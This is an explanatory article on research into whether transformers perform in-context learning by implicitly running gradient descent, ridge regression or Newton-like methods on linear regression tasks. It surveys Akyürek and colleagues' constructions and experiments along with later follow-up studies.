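# Akyürek et al. on in-context learning as implicit gradient descent

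## What did Akyürek and colleagues set out to find?

In-context learning is a trained neural network's ability to use examples in its input to make better predictions on a new task, without changing its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Research on it grew quickly after OpenAI presented the language model GPT-3 in 2020. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) gave GPT-3 worked examples of a task as ordinary text, typically 10 to 100, followed by a new case to complete. For example, a prompt could list French words with their English translations and end with an untranslated French word. On the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, GPT-3 answered 64.3% of questions correctly with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with more than one.

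This is puzzling because a neural network normally learns by changing its weights. To teach it a new task, an engineer repeatedly runs it on training data, measures its errors and adjusts the weights to reduce them. In-context learning involves only a forward pass, which is one run of the network from input to output with its weights fixed, yet the network's predictions still improve.

One explanation is that no real learning takes place. A model's training data, which covers much of the internet, probably includes something close to the task, and the examples may only help the model pick out the right pattern. Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learns new tasks from scratch or recognizes patterns from its training. Researchers still disagree. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, describe the mechanisms as "still largely unknown". De Wynter (2026),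 in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, argues that in-context learning does count as learning in the mathematical sense but generalizes poorly to unseen tasks.

Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2023), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, hypothesized that in at least some cases the network's hidden states, the vectors of numbers it computes as it processes the input, encode a second, much smaller model, and that the forward pass trains this small model on the examples. For a linear task, the small model can be just a short list of coefficients. These coefficients change while the large network's weights stay fixed, and they exist only while the network is processing that input. Zewe (2023), in the MIT News article *Solving a machine-learning mystery*, quotes Akyürek on the broader point that these models "don't just memorize these tasks."

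In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) describe a related concept from AI safety research called mesa-optimization, in which training produces a model that itself runs an optimization process. They call such a model a mesa-optimizer. They define an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or similar options for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents.

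*What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* has five authors: Ekin Akyürek, Dale Schuurmans, Jacob Andreas, Tengyu Ma and Denny Zhou, of Google Research, MIT and Stanford. Akyürek, then an MIT student, began the work as an intern at Google. The group posted the first version on the preprint server arXiv on November 28, 2022, and the latest revision in May 2023. The machine-learning conference ICLR 2023 selected the paper for an oral presentation and labelled it a "top 5% paper".

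They offer three lines of evidence:

- A mathematical proof shows that a transformer, the type of network behind GPT-3, can carry out a step of gradient descent or of ridge regression if its weights have suitable values.
- Comparisons of predictions show that trained transformers behave much like textbook regression methods, and most like least squares when the data contain no noise.
- Preliminary experiments on the hidden states recover quantities that a regression algorithm would need to compute, such as the coefficients of the fitted function.

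Gradient descent has since become the best-known part of this work. Hagiwara (2026) reviews the work on regression in *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* and finds that the solver is basically gradient descent, "except for a part of" Akyürek and colleagues' paper. Hagiwara adds that it remains unclear whether training produces the solvers that theorists have constructed.

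### The network and its training task

A transformer takes in a sequence of vectors, one for each position in the input. It holds a hidden state at every position, and each layer updates all the hidden states in two stages. In the first stage, attention, a position collects information from other positions. The layer scores how relevant each of them is, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes a weighted average of their contents. Several such operations, called heads, run in parallel. In the second stage, a small feed-forward network transforms the hidden state at each position separately. The layer adds its results to the existing hidden state, so information from earlier layers can persist.

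A transformer's depth is its number of layers, which limits how many operations it can perform in sequence. Its hidden size is the length of each hidden state, which limits how much it can store at each position. The transformers in the paper are autoregressive, meaning that the computation at each position can use information only from that position and earlier ones.

Akyürek and colleagues trained such networks directly to learn from examples. Each training sequence has the form x₁, f(x₁), x₂, f(x₂) and so on, where every x is a list of d random numbers and f is a linear function. A linear function multiplies each number in x by a coefficient and adds up the products, which in vector notation is f(x) = wᵀx. Inputs and outputs take alternate positions, padded with zeros to the same length. At each xᵢ the transformer has to predict f(xᵢ) from the pairs before it. Training looks for the transformer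 weights θ that solve

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(f(x_i)-T_\theta\big(x_1,f(x_1),\ldots,x_i\big)\Big)^2\right]$$

where T_θ is the transformer's prediction and the average runs over random draws of the function and the inputs. In the main experiments the inputs and the coefficients came from a standard normal distribution, and each sequence held 40 pairs.

Each sequence uses a new function f, so storing the coefficients of any one function in θ would be of little use. To predict well, the network needs a general method for getting from examples to predictions. The objective rewards accurate predictions regardless of method and has no term for regression, coefficients or gradient descent, so the network must learn its procedure in training.

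These networks were trained only on this task, not on text, so they are not language models. Zewe's article describes them as "very similar to large language models", which is true of their architecture but not their training. Akyürek later called tasks of this type "model problems" in the doctoral thesis *Inference-Time Learning Algorithms of Language Models* (Akyurek, 2025). *In-Context Language Learning* (2024) acknowledges "some divergence" between in-context linear regression and what models trained on large text collections do, so results on such tasks may not fully carry over to those models.

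### What earlier work had shown

Akyürek and colleagues follow the set-up of Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*. Garg and colleagues recount that earlier experiments gave conflicting evidence about whether language models learn tasks from the prompt or recognise them. On some tasks the models did well even when the outputs in the prompt were random, which suggests recognition more than learning. But they also managed other tasks that seemed to be new. Garg and colleagues avoided this difficulty by training transformers from scratch on synthetic functions, so that they knew exactly what the networks had been trained on.

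Akyürek and colleagues' main network had 12 layers and 9.5 million parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. They trained it on linear functions of 20 inputs and scaled its error so that always answering zero would score about 1. The transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 examples, when least squares recovers the function exactly, and 0.0006 after 40. Simpler methods, such as averaging the outputs of the nearest examples, did far worse.

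Memorization cannot account for this. The network was trained on about 32 million random functions. If it had stored them all and picked the best one for each new prompt, its error would still have been around 0.2. Garg and colleagues also trained a version on only 10,000 distinct functions. Picking the best of those would have given an error of about 0.5, but this version was nearly as accurate as the original.

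They also tested the main network on data unlike its training data. It performed well when the example inputs and the query (the new input that calls for a prediction) came from different regions of space. When the outputs contained noise, which was absent from its training data, its errors mostly tracked those of least squares. It was much less robust to changes of scale. When the inputs were three times their usual size, its error after 40 examples rose from 0.0006 to 0.58, whereas least squares would still have made no error. So the network had learned a method that works on new functions but doesn't perfectly match least squares.

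Besides plain linear functions, transformers trained separately for each type of function learned linear functions with only three non-zero coefficients, small decision trees and two-layer neural networks from examples in the input. For the neural networks, the transformer's error after 100 examples was 0.17, the same as that of an ordinary network fitted to those examples by a variant of gradient descent.

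Garg and colleagues had shown what transformers can learn in context, but not how, since many different procedures can produce a low error. To find out how, Akyürek and colleagues asked which learning algorithms a transformer can carry out and which of these it actually learns in training. Linear regression suits this purpose because, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, its statistically natural answers are known. An experimenter can compute what each candidate algorithm would predict and compare that with the transformer's output.

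### Three ways to fit the same examples

The three candidates that matter most are ordinary least squares, ridge regression and gradient descent. All of them take examples (xᵢ, yᵢ) and return a vector of coefficients w, which then gives the prediction wᵀx for a new input x. (Statisticians and machine-learning researchers also call these coefficients weights. They belong to the small linear model and are distinct from the weights of the transformer.)

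Ordinary least squares, or OLS, chooses the w with the smallest total squared error on the examples. Where many choices fit perfectly, it takes the one with the smallest coefficients, known as the minimum-norm solution. Ridge regression adds a penalty on large coefficients and minimizes

$$\sum_i \big(w^\top x_i-y_i\big)^2+\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$$

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. A larger λ pulls the coefficients closer to zero, which helps when the outputs are noisy and a perfect fit would mean fitting the noise. The problem has an exact solution,

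$$w^*=\big(X^\top X+\lambda I\big)^{-1}X^\top y$$

in which X is the matrix with one example input per row, y is the list of outputs and I is the identity matrix. Setting λ to zero gives OLS whenever the inverse exists. With too few examples it does not exist, and the minimum-norm solution is what the formula approaches as λ shrinks towards zero.

Gradient descent reaches its answer by a different route. It starts from some initial w, often all zeros, and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that lowers the error fastest. For a single example (x, y), the update in the paper is

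$$w' = w-2\alpha\big(x\,w^\top x-y\,x+\lambda w\big)$$

where α is the step size, or learning rate. Each step uses only multiplication, addition and subtraction. The exact solution also needs a matrix inverse and therefore division, a contrast that Hagiwara stresses because attention computes products so readily.

A small example shows how much the three algorithms can differ. Suppose the only example has input (1, 2) and output 3, and the task is to predict the output for (2, 1). The problem is under-determined because one example cannot determine two coefficients. Coefficients (1, 1) fit the example perfectly and predict 3 for the new input, but coefficients (3, 0) also fit perfectly and predict 6. The data give no reason to prefer either, so the prediction depends on how each algorithm selects coefficients.

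| Method | Coefficients | Output for the example (1, 2), where the true value is 3 | Prediction for (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step from zero, α = 0.05 | (0.3, 0.6) | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Ridge regression, λ = 1 | (0.5, 1.0) | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Minimum-norm OLS | (0.6, 1.2) | 3.0 | 2.4 |

The gradient step adds 2 × 0.05 × 3 = 0.3 times the example input, (1, 2), to the coefficients, which gets halfway to a perfect fit. Ridge regression multiplies the same vector by 3/(5 + 1), where 5 is the squared length of the input and 1 is the penalty. OLS leaves out the penalty and multiplies by 3/5, which fits the example exactly.

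Such differences let an experimenter tell the algorithms apart. If a trained transformer receives the same example and query, an output near 2.4 suggests least squares, while one near 1.2 suggests a single gradient step. The test works best on under-determined problems, because once there are enough noise-free examples to fix every coefficient, only one linear function fits, and any method that fits the data perfectly must return it.

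The test also cannot distinguish least squares from a long run of gradient steps, because it compares only predictions. It can distinguish least squares, which predicts 2.4 for (2, 1), from a single gradient step, which predicts 1.2. But if gradient descent repeats its step on the same example, with no penalty, its prediction rises to 1.8, 2.1 and 2.25, approaching 2.4.

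## Can a transformer carry out gradient descent or ridge regression?

Akyürek and colleagues prove that a transformer can carry out gradient descent or ridge regression. They write out values for the weights and show that a network with those weights produces the right predictions. This part of the paper involves no training. Earlier theorems showed that transformers can in principle compute a very wide range of functions, but those results generally require very high precision, very deep networks or an external memory tape. Akyürek and colleagues wanted constructions closer in size to real networks.

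### Four building blocks

The proof resembles a small programming language. It treats each hidden state as a column of numbered slots and defines four operations on them:

- `mov` copies numbers from one position's slots to those of a later position.
- `mul` multiplies two vectors or matrices that sit in the same hidden state.
- `div` divides numbers by the absolute value of another number.
- `aff` adds up numbers with fixed multipliers and can include a constant.

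A single transformer layer can perform any one of these operations. It performs `mov` using attention. The position embeddings, which are vectors that mark each place in the sequence, are chosen so that the position to copy from scores far higher than the rest. Softmax then turns the scores into attention weights. If the right position scores 10 and two others score 0, the right one receives 99.99% of the weight, and the weighted average is almost an exact copy. Since a layer adds its results to the existing hidden state, a second attention head subtracts whatever the destination slots held before.

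Multiplication is harder, because a feed-forward network multiplies its inputs by fixed weights and never by each other. Akyürek and colleagues get around this with GeLU, a smooth curve that the network applies to each number between its two sets of weights. Near zero, GeLU(x) is approximately x/2 + x²/√(2π). The squares make multiplication possible, because (x + y)² − x² − y² = 2xy, and the x/2 terms cancel. This gives

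$$\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}}\,\Big(\mathrm{GeLU}(x+y)-\mathrm{GeLU}(x)-\mathrm{GeLU}(y)\Big)\approx xy$$

For 0.1 times 0.2, the three GeLU values are 0.18537, 0.05398 and 0.11585, and the formula gives about 0.0195 instead of 0.02, an error of 2.6%. When both numbers are ten times smaller, the error falls to about 0.03%, so the construction shrinks its numbers before the GeLU and scales the result back up. Many such products in parallel make up a matrix product.

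For `aff`, the GeLU must not change its input. GeLU(x) is almost equal to x when x is large and positive, so the layer adds a large constant before the GeLU and subtracts it afterwards.

The transformer divides using layer normalization, a standard component that subtracts the mean of a hidden state's entries and divides them by their standard deviation. To divide 3 by 6, for example, the network can set four entries to 600, 0.03, −600.03 and 0. Their mean is zero, and the two large entries make the standard deviation about 424, which is proportional to the 6. Normalization divides the 0.03 by this number, and multiplying the result by a known constant gives 0.49999.

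These tricks are approximations that mix very large and very small numbers. In theory they can be made arbitrarily accurate, but real computers have finite precision, and later work found that trained transformers have difficulty reaching high precision.

### One step of gradient descent

In Theorem 1, Akyürek and colleagues prove that a transformer can compute the prediction that results from a single gradient step on a single example. A constant number of layers and a hidden size of O(d), which grows at most in proportion to the number of inputs d, are enough. The table shows their chain of nine operations for the earlier example, with input (1, 2), output 3 and query (2, 1), starting from zero coefficients with α = 0.05 and no penalty.

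| Operation | What it computes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `mov` | Copy x to the position that holds y | (1, 2) next to 3 |
| `aff` | Current prediction, wᵀx | 0 |
| `aff` | Residual, wᵀx − y | −3 |
| `mul` | Gradient term, x(wᵀx − y) | (−3, −6) |
| `aff` | Write down the starting coefficients, w | (0, 0) |
| `aff` | Add the penalty term, λw | (−3, −6) |
| `aff` | New coefficients, w′ | (0.3, 0.6) |
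| `mov` | Copy w′ to the query's position | (0.3, 0.6) next to (2, 1) |
| `mul` | New prediction, w′ multiplied by the query | 1.2 |

The starting coefficients, α and λ are part of the transformer's weights, while x, y and the query come from the input. (The penalty term here has the plus sign of the paper's update formula. The appendix prints a minus, which would push the coefficients away from zero.)

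To learn from a second example, the network must repeat the procedure starting from the coefficients (0.3, 0.6). The first block of layers has to finish computing these, so the second step needs another block after it. A pass through n examples therefore takes on the order of n layers. The hidden size grows much more slowly because each block can reuse the previous block's slots.

If each operation takes one layer, running this chain on every example in a 39-example prompt, one after another, would take several hundred layers. The best network that Akyürek and colleagues trained has 16 layers, so it cannot be doing this, regardless of its predictions.

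### Ridge regression, one example at a time

The exact ridge solution requires the inverse of XᵀX + λI, which is too much for one layer. But XᵀX is a sum with one term, xxᵀ, for each example, and the Sherman–Morrison formula gives the new inverse after the addition of such a term. If M is the matrix so far (symmetric and invertible) and x is the next example's input, then

$$\big(M+xx^\top\big)^{-1}=M^{-1}-\frac{zz^\top}{1+x^\top z},\qquad z=M^{-1}x$$

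The denominator is a single number, so the formula replaces a matrix inversion with multiplications and one division. The procedure starts from λI, whose inverse is I/λ, and adds the examples one at a time. By Theorem 2, a transformer can compute the prediction after one such update with a constant number of layers and a hidden size of O(d²).

In the running example with λ = 1, the denominator is 1 + 1² + 2² = 6, and the new inverse is

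$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}-\frac{1}{6}\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\2&4\end{pmatrix}=\frac{1}{6}\begin{pmatrix}5&-2\\-2&2\end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying this by the input times the output, (3, 6), gives coefficients of (0.5, 1) and a prediction of 2 for the query, which matches ridge regression. `div` ignores signs, but this causes no error here because the denominator is always positive.

Ridge regression needs a larger hidden size because it has to store whole d × d matrices at one position. When d = 8, the quantities in the paper's appendix fill 235 slots for ridge regression and 35 for the gradient step, not counting working space. Ridge regression also needs on the order of n layers for n examples, but it reaches the exact solution, which one pass of gradient descent usually does not.

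### A gradient step in a single layer

A much simpler construction appeared in December 2022, a few weeks after the first version of Akyürek and colleagues' paper. It comes from von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, which the conference ICML published the following year. They use linear attention, which leaves out the softmax, and they put each input and its output together at one position. One attention layer can then take a gradient step on all N examples at once, with no feed-forward network. Starting from zero coefficients, its prediction is

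$$\hat y=\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,\big(x_i^\top x_{\text{query}}\big)$$

where η is the step size. Attention already compares positions by multiplying their contents and adds up the results, which is all that this formula requires. In the running example, the product of (1, 2) and (2, 1) is 4, so a step size of 0.1 gives 0.1 × 3 × 4 = 1.2, as before. (Because of a factor of two in the definitions, η = 0.1 corresponds to α = 0.05.)

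The layer subtracts the updated linear model's prediction from each example's output, which here reduces the 3 to 1.5. The coefficients (0.3, 0.6) never appear in the network. A second identical layer uses the remaining 1.5 to add 0.6 to the prediction, bringing it to 1.8, exactly as a second gradient step would. The number of layers therefore depends on the number of gradient steps, not on the number of examples.

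This construction is small enough to compare easily with a trained network. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear-attention layer on random problems with ten inputs and ten examples, and tuned the step size of the constructed layer. On 10,000 new problems, the two layers had the same average error and made almost identical predictions. After a correction for a harmless difference in scale, the trained weight matrices also closely resembled the constructed ones, and a layer with the average of both sets of weights performed equally well. On inputs larger than those in training, both layers got worse in the same way. These results are much stronger evidence than similar predictions alone. Von Oswald and colleagues describe their trained models as mesa-optimizers.

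Deeper models outperformed the same number of plain gradient steps. Von Oswald and colleagues could reproduce their behaviour with a variant they call GD++, in which every layer also changes the example inputs:

$$x_j \leftarrow (I-\gamma XX^\top)\,x_j$$

In this formula, X has one example per column, and γ is a small number that training can set. The change shrinks the inputs most in the directions where they vary most. This helps because a step size that is safe in directions where the error is steep makes little progress where it is shallow, which slows plain gradient descent. If the steepness is 5 in one direction and 1 in another, GD++ with γ = 0.1 changes these to 1.25 and 0.81, so a single step size suits both.

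A model that applied the same layer twice matched GD++ almost perfectly. The predictions of a model with five different layers also agreed closely with GD++, but only after the researchers fitted a separate step size and γ for each layer. Averaging this model's weights with the constructed ones raised the error, so the evidence that it runs GD++ comes mainly from its behaviour.

The match also weakened as the networks became more like ordinary transformers. A single softmax head could not reproduce a gradient step. Two heads came closer, because one could cancel an unwanted offset in the other. Layer normalization reduced both accuracy and agreement with gradient descent. When inputs and outputs took separate positions, as they do in Akyürek and colleagues' experiments, a two-layer model matched only one gradient step and took about ten times as long to train. Its first layer apparently had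 to merge each input with its output before the second could carry out the step.

### Does training find such weights?

A construction proves that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. Akyürek and colleagues acknowledge that their results concern what a transformer can implement, "though not necessarily learn". Von Oswald and colleagues raise the same doubt about the nine-operation chain, partly because its weight matrices are mostly zeros, unlike those of real language models.

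Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, give a partial reply. They ask which weights minimize the training objective. For one layer of linear attention, with inputs and coefficients from normal distributions, they prove that the best possible model performs one step of preconditioned gradient descent. Preconditioning means multiplying the gradient by a matrix, here called A, so that the step can be longer in some directions than in others:

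$$w'=w-A\,\nabla R(w)$$

where ∇R(w) is the gradient of the average error on the examples. If the inputs have a variance of 1 in every direction, A only multiplies the gradient by n/(n + d + 1), and the step is ordinary gradient descent. Otherwise the model takes longer steps, relative to the gradient, in directions where the inputs vary less. With ten examples and variances of 4 and 1 in two directions, the multipliers are about 0.20 and 0.63. Having fewer examples makes all the multipliers smaller, which limits overfitting much as a ridge penalty does.

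This helps explain why von Oswald and colleagues' single layers ended up so close to their construction. Ahn and colleagues add that Zhang, Frei and Bartlett separately proved that training converges to this optimum. But one layer of linear attention can only add up products of its inputs. It cannot compute an exact least-squares solution, so it has few alternatives to gradient descent. Training also fixes the matrix A, so A does not adapt to the examples in a particular prompt.

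The proofs are weaker for deeper models. Ahn and colleagues show that certain forms of preconditioned gradient descent correspond to critical points, where the training objective is essentially flat. The objective can have several critical points, and they need not be minima. In experiments, three-layer models converged to the predicted weights with errors close to zero, although the researchers had fixed many of the other weights at zero. In one of these settings, where the inputs vary equally in all directions, the algorithm is GD++. None of the proofs covers softmax attention.

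Two papers from 2026 turn to the other half of Akyürek and colleagues' proof and test whether trained networks use layer normalization to divide. The first is by Hagiwara (2026), in *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task*, and considers regression with a single input. The least-squares prediction for a new input u is then

$$\bar y+\frac{C}{V}\,(u-\bar x)$$

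where x̄ and ȳ are the averages of the example inputs and outputs, V is the variance of the inputs and C is their covariance with the outputs. The formula needs only one division by a quantity that varies between prompts. Hagiwara constructs a linear-attention network for it with two layers and a hidden size of just four. The first layer subtracts the averages, and the second computes C and V and divides them through layer normalization. This version requires many examples, because the query also enters the averages and distorts them slightly. The follow-up, *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task*, removes the problem with a mask that excludes the query.

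For each paper, Hagiwara trained ten networks of this size and checked whether the scaling in the second layer's normalization tracked 1/V, as it would if the network were using it for the division. In each paper, the correlation exceeded 0.9 in two of the ten runs. The most accurate run had a correlation of only 0.51 in the first paper but 0.97 in the second, and Hagiwara could express the output of the latter run almost exactly in the terms of the least-squares formula.

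The training set-up made this result more likely, because the networks learned from least-squares predictions instead of noisy outputs and a penalty pushed unneeded weights towards zero. Accuracy alone also doesn't rule out gradient descent. Four steps of gradient descent with a well-chosen step size gave an error of 0.000061, compared with 0.000058 for the best network. Hagiwara suggests that two layers may be too few for that many steps, and that gradient descent may become effective in larger networks. Most of the runs with weaker correlations also had low errors, so even networks this small may compute the least-squares answer in more than one way.

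## Which algorithm do trained transformers behave like?

In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek and colleagues also trained transformers in the ordinary way and compared their predictions with those of textbook methods. Their best network's predictions nearly match those of least squares on noiseless data and ridge regression on noisy data. They match a single step of gradient descent much less closely. Later researchers found that the close match weakens at high precision and on many kinds of unfamiliar data.

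### Two measures of agreement

The squared prediction difference (SPD) measures how far apart the predictions of two methods are. If A₁ and A₂ each turn a set of examples D into a prediction for a new input x′, then

$$\mathrm{SPD}(A_1,A_2)=\mathbb{E}_{D,\,x'}\Big[\big(A_1(D)(x')-A_2(D)(x')\big)^2\Big]$$

where the average runs over random sets of examples and random new inputs. In the running example, with input (1, 2), output 3 and new input (2, 1), least squares predicts 2.4 and ridge regression with λ = 1 predicts 2.0. This one case contributes 0.4² = 0.16.

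The implicit linear weight difference (ILWD) compares coefficients instead. A transformer outputs only predictions, so Akyürek and colleagues give it the same examples with many different new inputs x′ᵢ, collect its predictions ŷᵢ and fit a linear function to them:

$$\hat w_A=\arg\min_w\sum_i\big(\hat y_i-w^\top x'_i\big)^2,\qquad \mathrm{ILWD}(A_1,A_2)=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\hat w_{A_1}-\hat w_{A_2}\rVert^2$$

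In the running example, the coefficients are (0.6, 1.2) for least squares and (0.5, 1.0) for ridge regression, so the squared distance between them is 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05. With standard normal inputs, SPD and ILWD are equal for any two linear methods. They can differ only if one method's predictions are not a linear function of the new input.

The main experiments use functions of d = 8 inputs. Akyürek and colleagues tried networks with 1 to 16 layers, hidden sizes from 16 to 1,024 and up to 8 attention heads. The most accurate network had 16 layers, a hidden size of 512 and 4 heads. Training took 500,000 steps. They divide SPD by d, so a method that always predicted zero would score 1 against the true function.

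### Least squares without noise

On noise-free data, the normalized difference between the transformer and OLS is below 0.01 for almost any number of examples. The transformer matches ridge regression with λ = 0.1, one gradient step on all the examples together, and one pass of gradient descent through the examples one at a time considerably less well. Averaging the outputs of the three nearest examples fits especially badly.

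The under-determined cases, with fewer than eight examples, are the most informative. Here the transformer reliably follows the minimum-norm solution, probably because the true coefficients in its training data come from a normal distribution centred on zero, which makes small ones more likely. In the running example, every pair with w₁ + 2w₂ = 3 fits. The average of these pairs, weighted by probability, is (0.6, 1.2), the minimum-norm solution. Predicting from this average gives the lowest expected squared error.

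These comparisons do not rule out that the transformers behave like many steps of gradient descent, which would give the same predictions as OLS. Akyürek and colleagues tested only a single gradient step and a single pass over the examples, with two step sizes for each.

### Ridge regression with noise

In a second experiment, Akyürek and colleagues added random noise with variance σ² to the outputs and drew the true coefficients from a normal distribution with variance τ². A set of coefficients is now plausible if it fits the examples well and is not too large. The most plausible set minimizes

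$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_i\big(w^\top x_i-y_i\big)^2+\frac{1}{\tau^2}\lVert w\rVert^2$$

Multiplying this by σ² turns it into ridge regression with λ = σ²/τ². Because the distributions are normal, the most plausible coefficients are also the average ones. Ridge regression with this penalty is therefore the Bayes-optimal predictor, meaning it has the lowest expected error given how the tasks and noise are generated. As the noise shrinks to zero, the predictor becomes OLS, so the noise-free result is a special case.

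The table gives the normalized SPD between the transformer and each method, in units of 10⁻⁵, averaged over under-determined problems. The figures come from the conference version of *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*

| Method | σ²/τ² = 0 | 1/16 | 1/9 | 1/4 | 4/9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLS | **1.25** | 13.4 | 39.6 | 151 | 413 |
| Ridge, λ = 1/16 | 11.0 | **3.29** | 11.2 | 82.4 | 292 |
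| Ridge, λ = 1/9 | 34.9 | 9.65 | **3.86** | 45.0 | 215 |
| Ridge, λ = 1/4 | 169 | 86.4 | 43.9 | **3.30** | 68.1 |
| Ridge, λ = 4/9 | 483 | 309 | 221 | 75.2 | **6.10** |

In every column, the method with the Bayes-optimal penalty is closest to the network. At a ratio of 1/16, the difference is 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ for that method and 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ for OLS, about four times as large. At 4/9, the difference for OLS is nearly 70 times as large as for the Bayes-optimal penalty. A few noisy examples give little information about σ and τ, so the network presumably learned the penalty from its training data.

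### Smaller networks

Akyürek and colleagues also varied network depth, again on noise-free data. One-layer networks come closest to a single gradient step, but even that fit is poor. Networks with two to four layers come closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more match OLS. Since OLS is optimal on noise-free data, the shallow networks are not Bayes-optimal predictors.

A few steps of gradient descent leave the coefficients too small, as ridge regression does. In the running example, two gradient steps predict 1.8, and so does ridge regression with λ = 5/3. A network whose predictions resemble those of ridge regression could therefore be running an iterative method that has not converged.

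Networks also start to resemble ridge regression only once their hidden size reaches about 16 for 8 inputs and about 32 for 16 inputs. The ridge construction in the proof needs a much larger hidden size, so these networks cannot be using it. In an appendix, Akyürek and colleagues repeated the search for seven problem sizes from 1 to 20 inputs. A single attention head was always enough to bring the network closer to OLS than to ridge regression with λ = 0.1.

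Another appendix complicates the match with OLS. For a fixed set of examples, OLS, ridge regression and gradient descent all produce a prediction that is exactly linear in the new input. Akyürek and colleagues measured how close the transformer's predictions are to linear. They are only approximately linear when there are few examples, and become more so as the number of examples approaches the number of inputs. Akyürek and colleagues conclude that the functions the network can produce are "not purely linear". So even their best network does not simply compute a list of coefficients and multiply it by the query.

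### Why a match does not identify the algorithm

The Bayes-optimal predictor minimizes the training objective, so any network that trains well must make nearly the same predictions as OLS or ridge regression on data like its training data, however it computes them. Akyürek and colleagues therefore describe these experiments as showing what the network computes, and address how it does so in their work on hidden states.

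Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, give an example from another task, in which a two-layer transformer predicts the next state of a random process from the states so far. One circuit they traced looks up what followed earlier occurrences of the current state. Another compresses the whole sequence into a summary and decodes a prediction from it. The trained networks used the summary circuit to recognize processes from their training data, but a minimal model of the same circuit could also predict new processes optimally, so two quite different mechanisms can give the same optimal output.

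### Newton's method, layer by layer

In *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) examined a transformer's predictions partway through the network. They trained a 12-layer transformer on functions of 20 inputs, froze it, and fitted a new output readout to the hidden states of each layer. For each layer, they calculated how many steps of a textbook algorithm would best reproduce that layer's errors.

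Their main candidates were gradient descent and the iterative Newton's method. Newton's method is second-order, meaning that it uses the curvature of the error as well as its slope. It begins with a rough estimate M of the inverse of S = XᵀX and repeatedly improves it:

$$M_{k+1}=2M_k-M_kSM_k,\qquad w_k=M_kX^\top y$$

Suppose both methods start from a prediction of 1.2 in the running example, where the OLS answer is 2.4. Gradient descent goes to 1.8, 2.1, 2.25 and 2.325, halving the remaining error at each step. Newton's method goes to 1.8, 2.25, 2.391 and 2.39996, because each step squares the remaining error, measured as a fraction of the OLS answer.

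The transformer's progress resembles that of Newton's method. Between layers 3 and 9, each layer advances by roughly three Newton iterations, and the last few layers essentially give the OLS answer. Gradient descent would need a number of steps that grows exponentially with depth to match this progress, and some layers each make as much progress as hundreds of gradient steps.

Fu and colleagues then made the problem harder for gradient descent by giving the inputs a variance of 100 in half the directions and 1 in the other half. Gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps to converge. The transformer still matched 21 Newton iterations, as it had on the easier data. The directions changed at random with every sequence, so a fixed preconditioning matrix, like the one in Ahn and colleagues' one-layer result, could not have corrected for the uneven variances.

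This is good evidence against plain gradient descent in deep softmax transformers, but weaker evidence for Newton's method. Fu and colleagues found a similar pattern for BFGS, another fast method, and claim only that transformers approximately implement "some second-order method". They also note that Vladymyrov and colleagues later found that a variant of gradient descent can mimic Newton's method. Fu and colleagues trained each readout to be as accurate as possible, so their results show how good a prediction can be extracted from each layer, but don't prove that the network itself forms that prediction there.

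Fu and colleagues also prove that a transformer can carry out k Newton iterations with k + 8 layers and a hidden size proportional to d, partly by reusing the `mov`, `mul` and `aff` operations. In their experiments with 20 inputs, hidden sizes of 32 and 64 were enough to mimic OLS, while smaller ones failed.

### Precision and scale

A textbook algorithm should also become more precise with more steps and work on numbers of any reasonable size. Liu, Grogan and colleagues (2025) tested both properties in *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*. They trained transformers with up to 64 layers and used noise-free problems with 20 examples and 5 unknowns, each with only one correct answer.

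At first, extra layers reduced the error faster than extra gradient steps would, as Fu and colleagues found. The gains then faded, with little difference between 32 and 64 layers. The squared error stalled near 10⁻⁸, while gradient descent continued to the limit of the computer's precision, almost a million times lower. Where the error stalls depends on the set-up. *Can Transformers Solve Least Squares to High Precision?*, an earlier workshop version by Liu, Grogan and colleagues, reported a plateau at 10⁻⁵.

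Liu and colleagues trace part of the problem to multiplication. Two-layer transformers learned to copy numbers and apply linear maps with an error of about 10⁻⁸, but even eight-layer transformers only reached an error of 10⁻⁶ when multiplying pairs of numbers. They also prove that a single one-head layer of softmax attention cannot square its inputs exactly. Akyürek and colleagues' construction avoids this limit by doing approximate multiplication in the feed-forward network.

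An error that stalls at 10⁻⁸ is compatible with an approximate version of a standard algorithm. Fu and colleagues suggest that once the error is tiny, training does little to make the later layers more exact. The effect of scale is harder to explain as approximation. When Liu and colleagues made the regression targets ten times larger, the squared error of a 12-layer transformer grew by a factor of 10⁸. The same change would increase the squared error of OLS, ridge regression with a fixed penalty, Newton's method or gradient descent from zero by a factor of only 100, because their predictions are proportional to the targets.

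Scaling the inputs is a less decisive test, because gradient descent with a fixed step size can fail it too. In the running example, each step multiplies the remaining error by 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, where 5 is the squared length of the input. Tripling the input raises its squared length to 45, so the factor becomes 1 − 0.1 × 45 = −3.5 and the error grows with each step. Garg and colleagues' network did poorly on tripled inputs, which is evidence against exact least squares but not against gradient descent.

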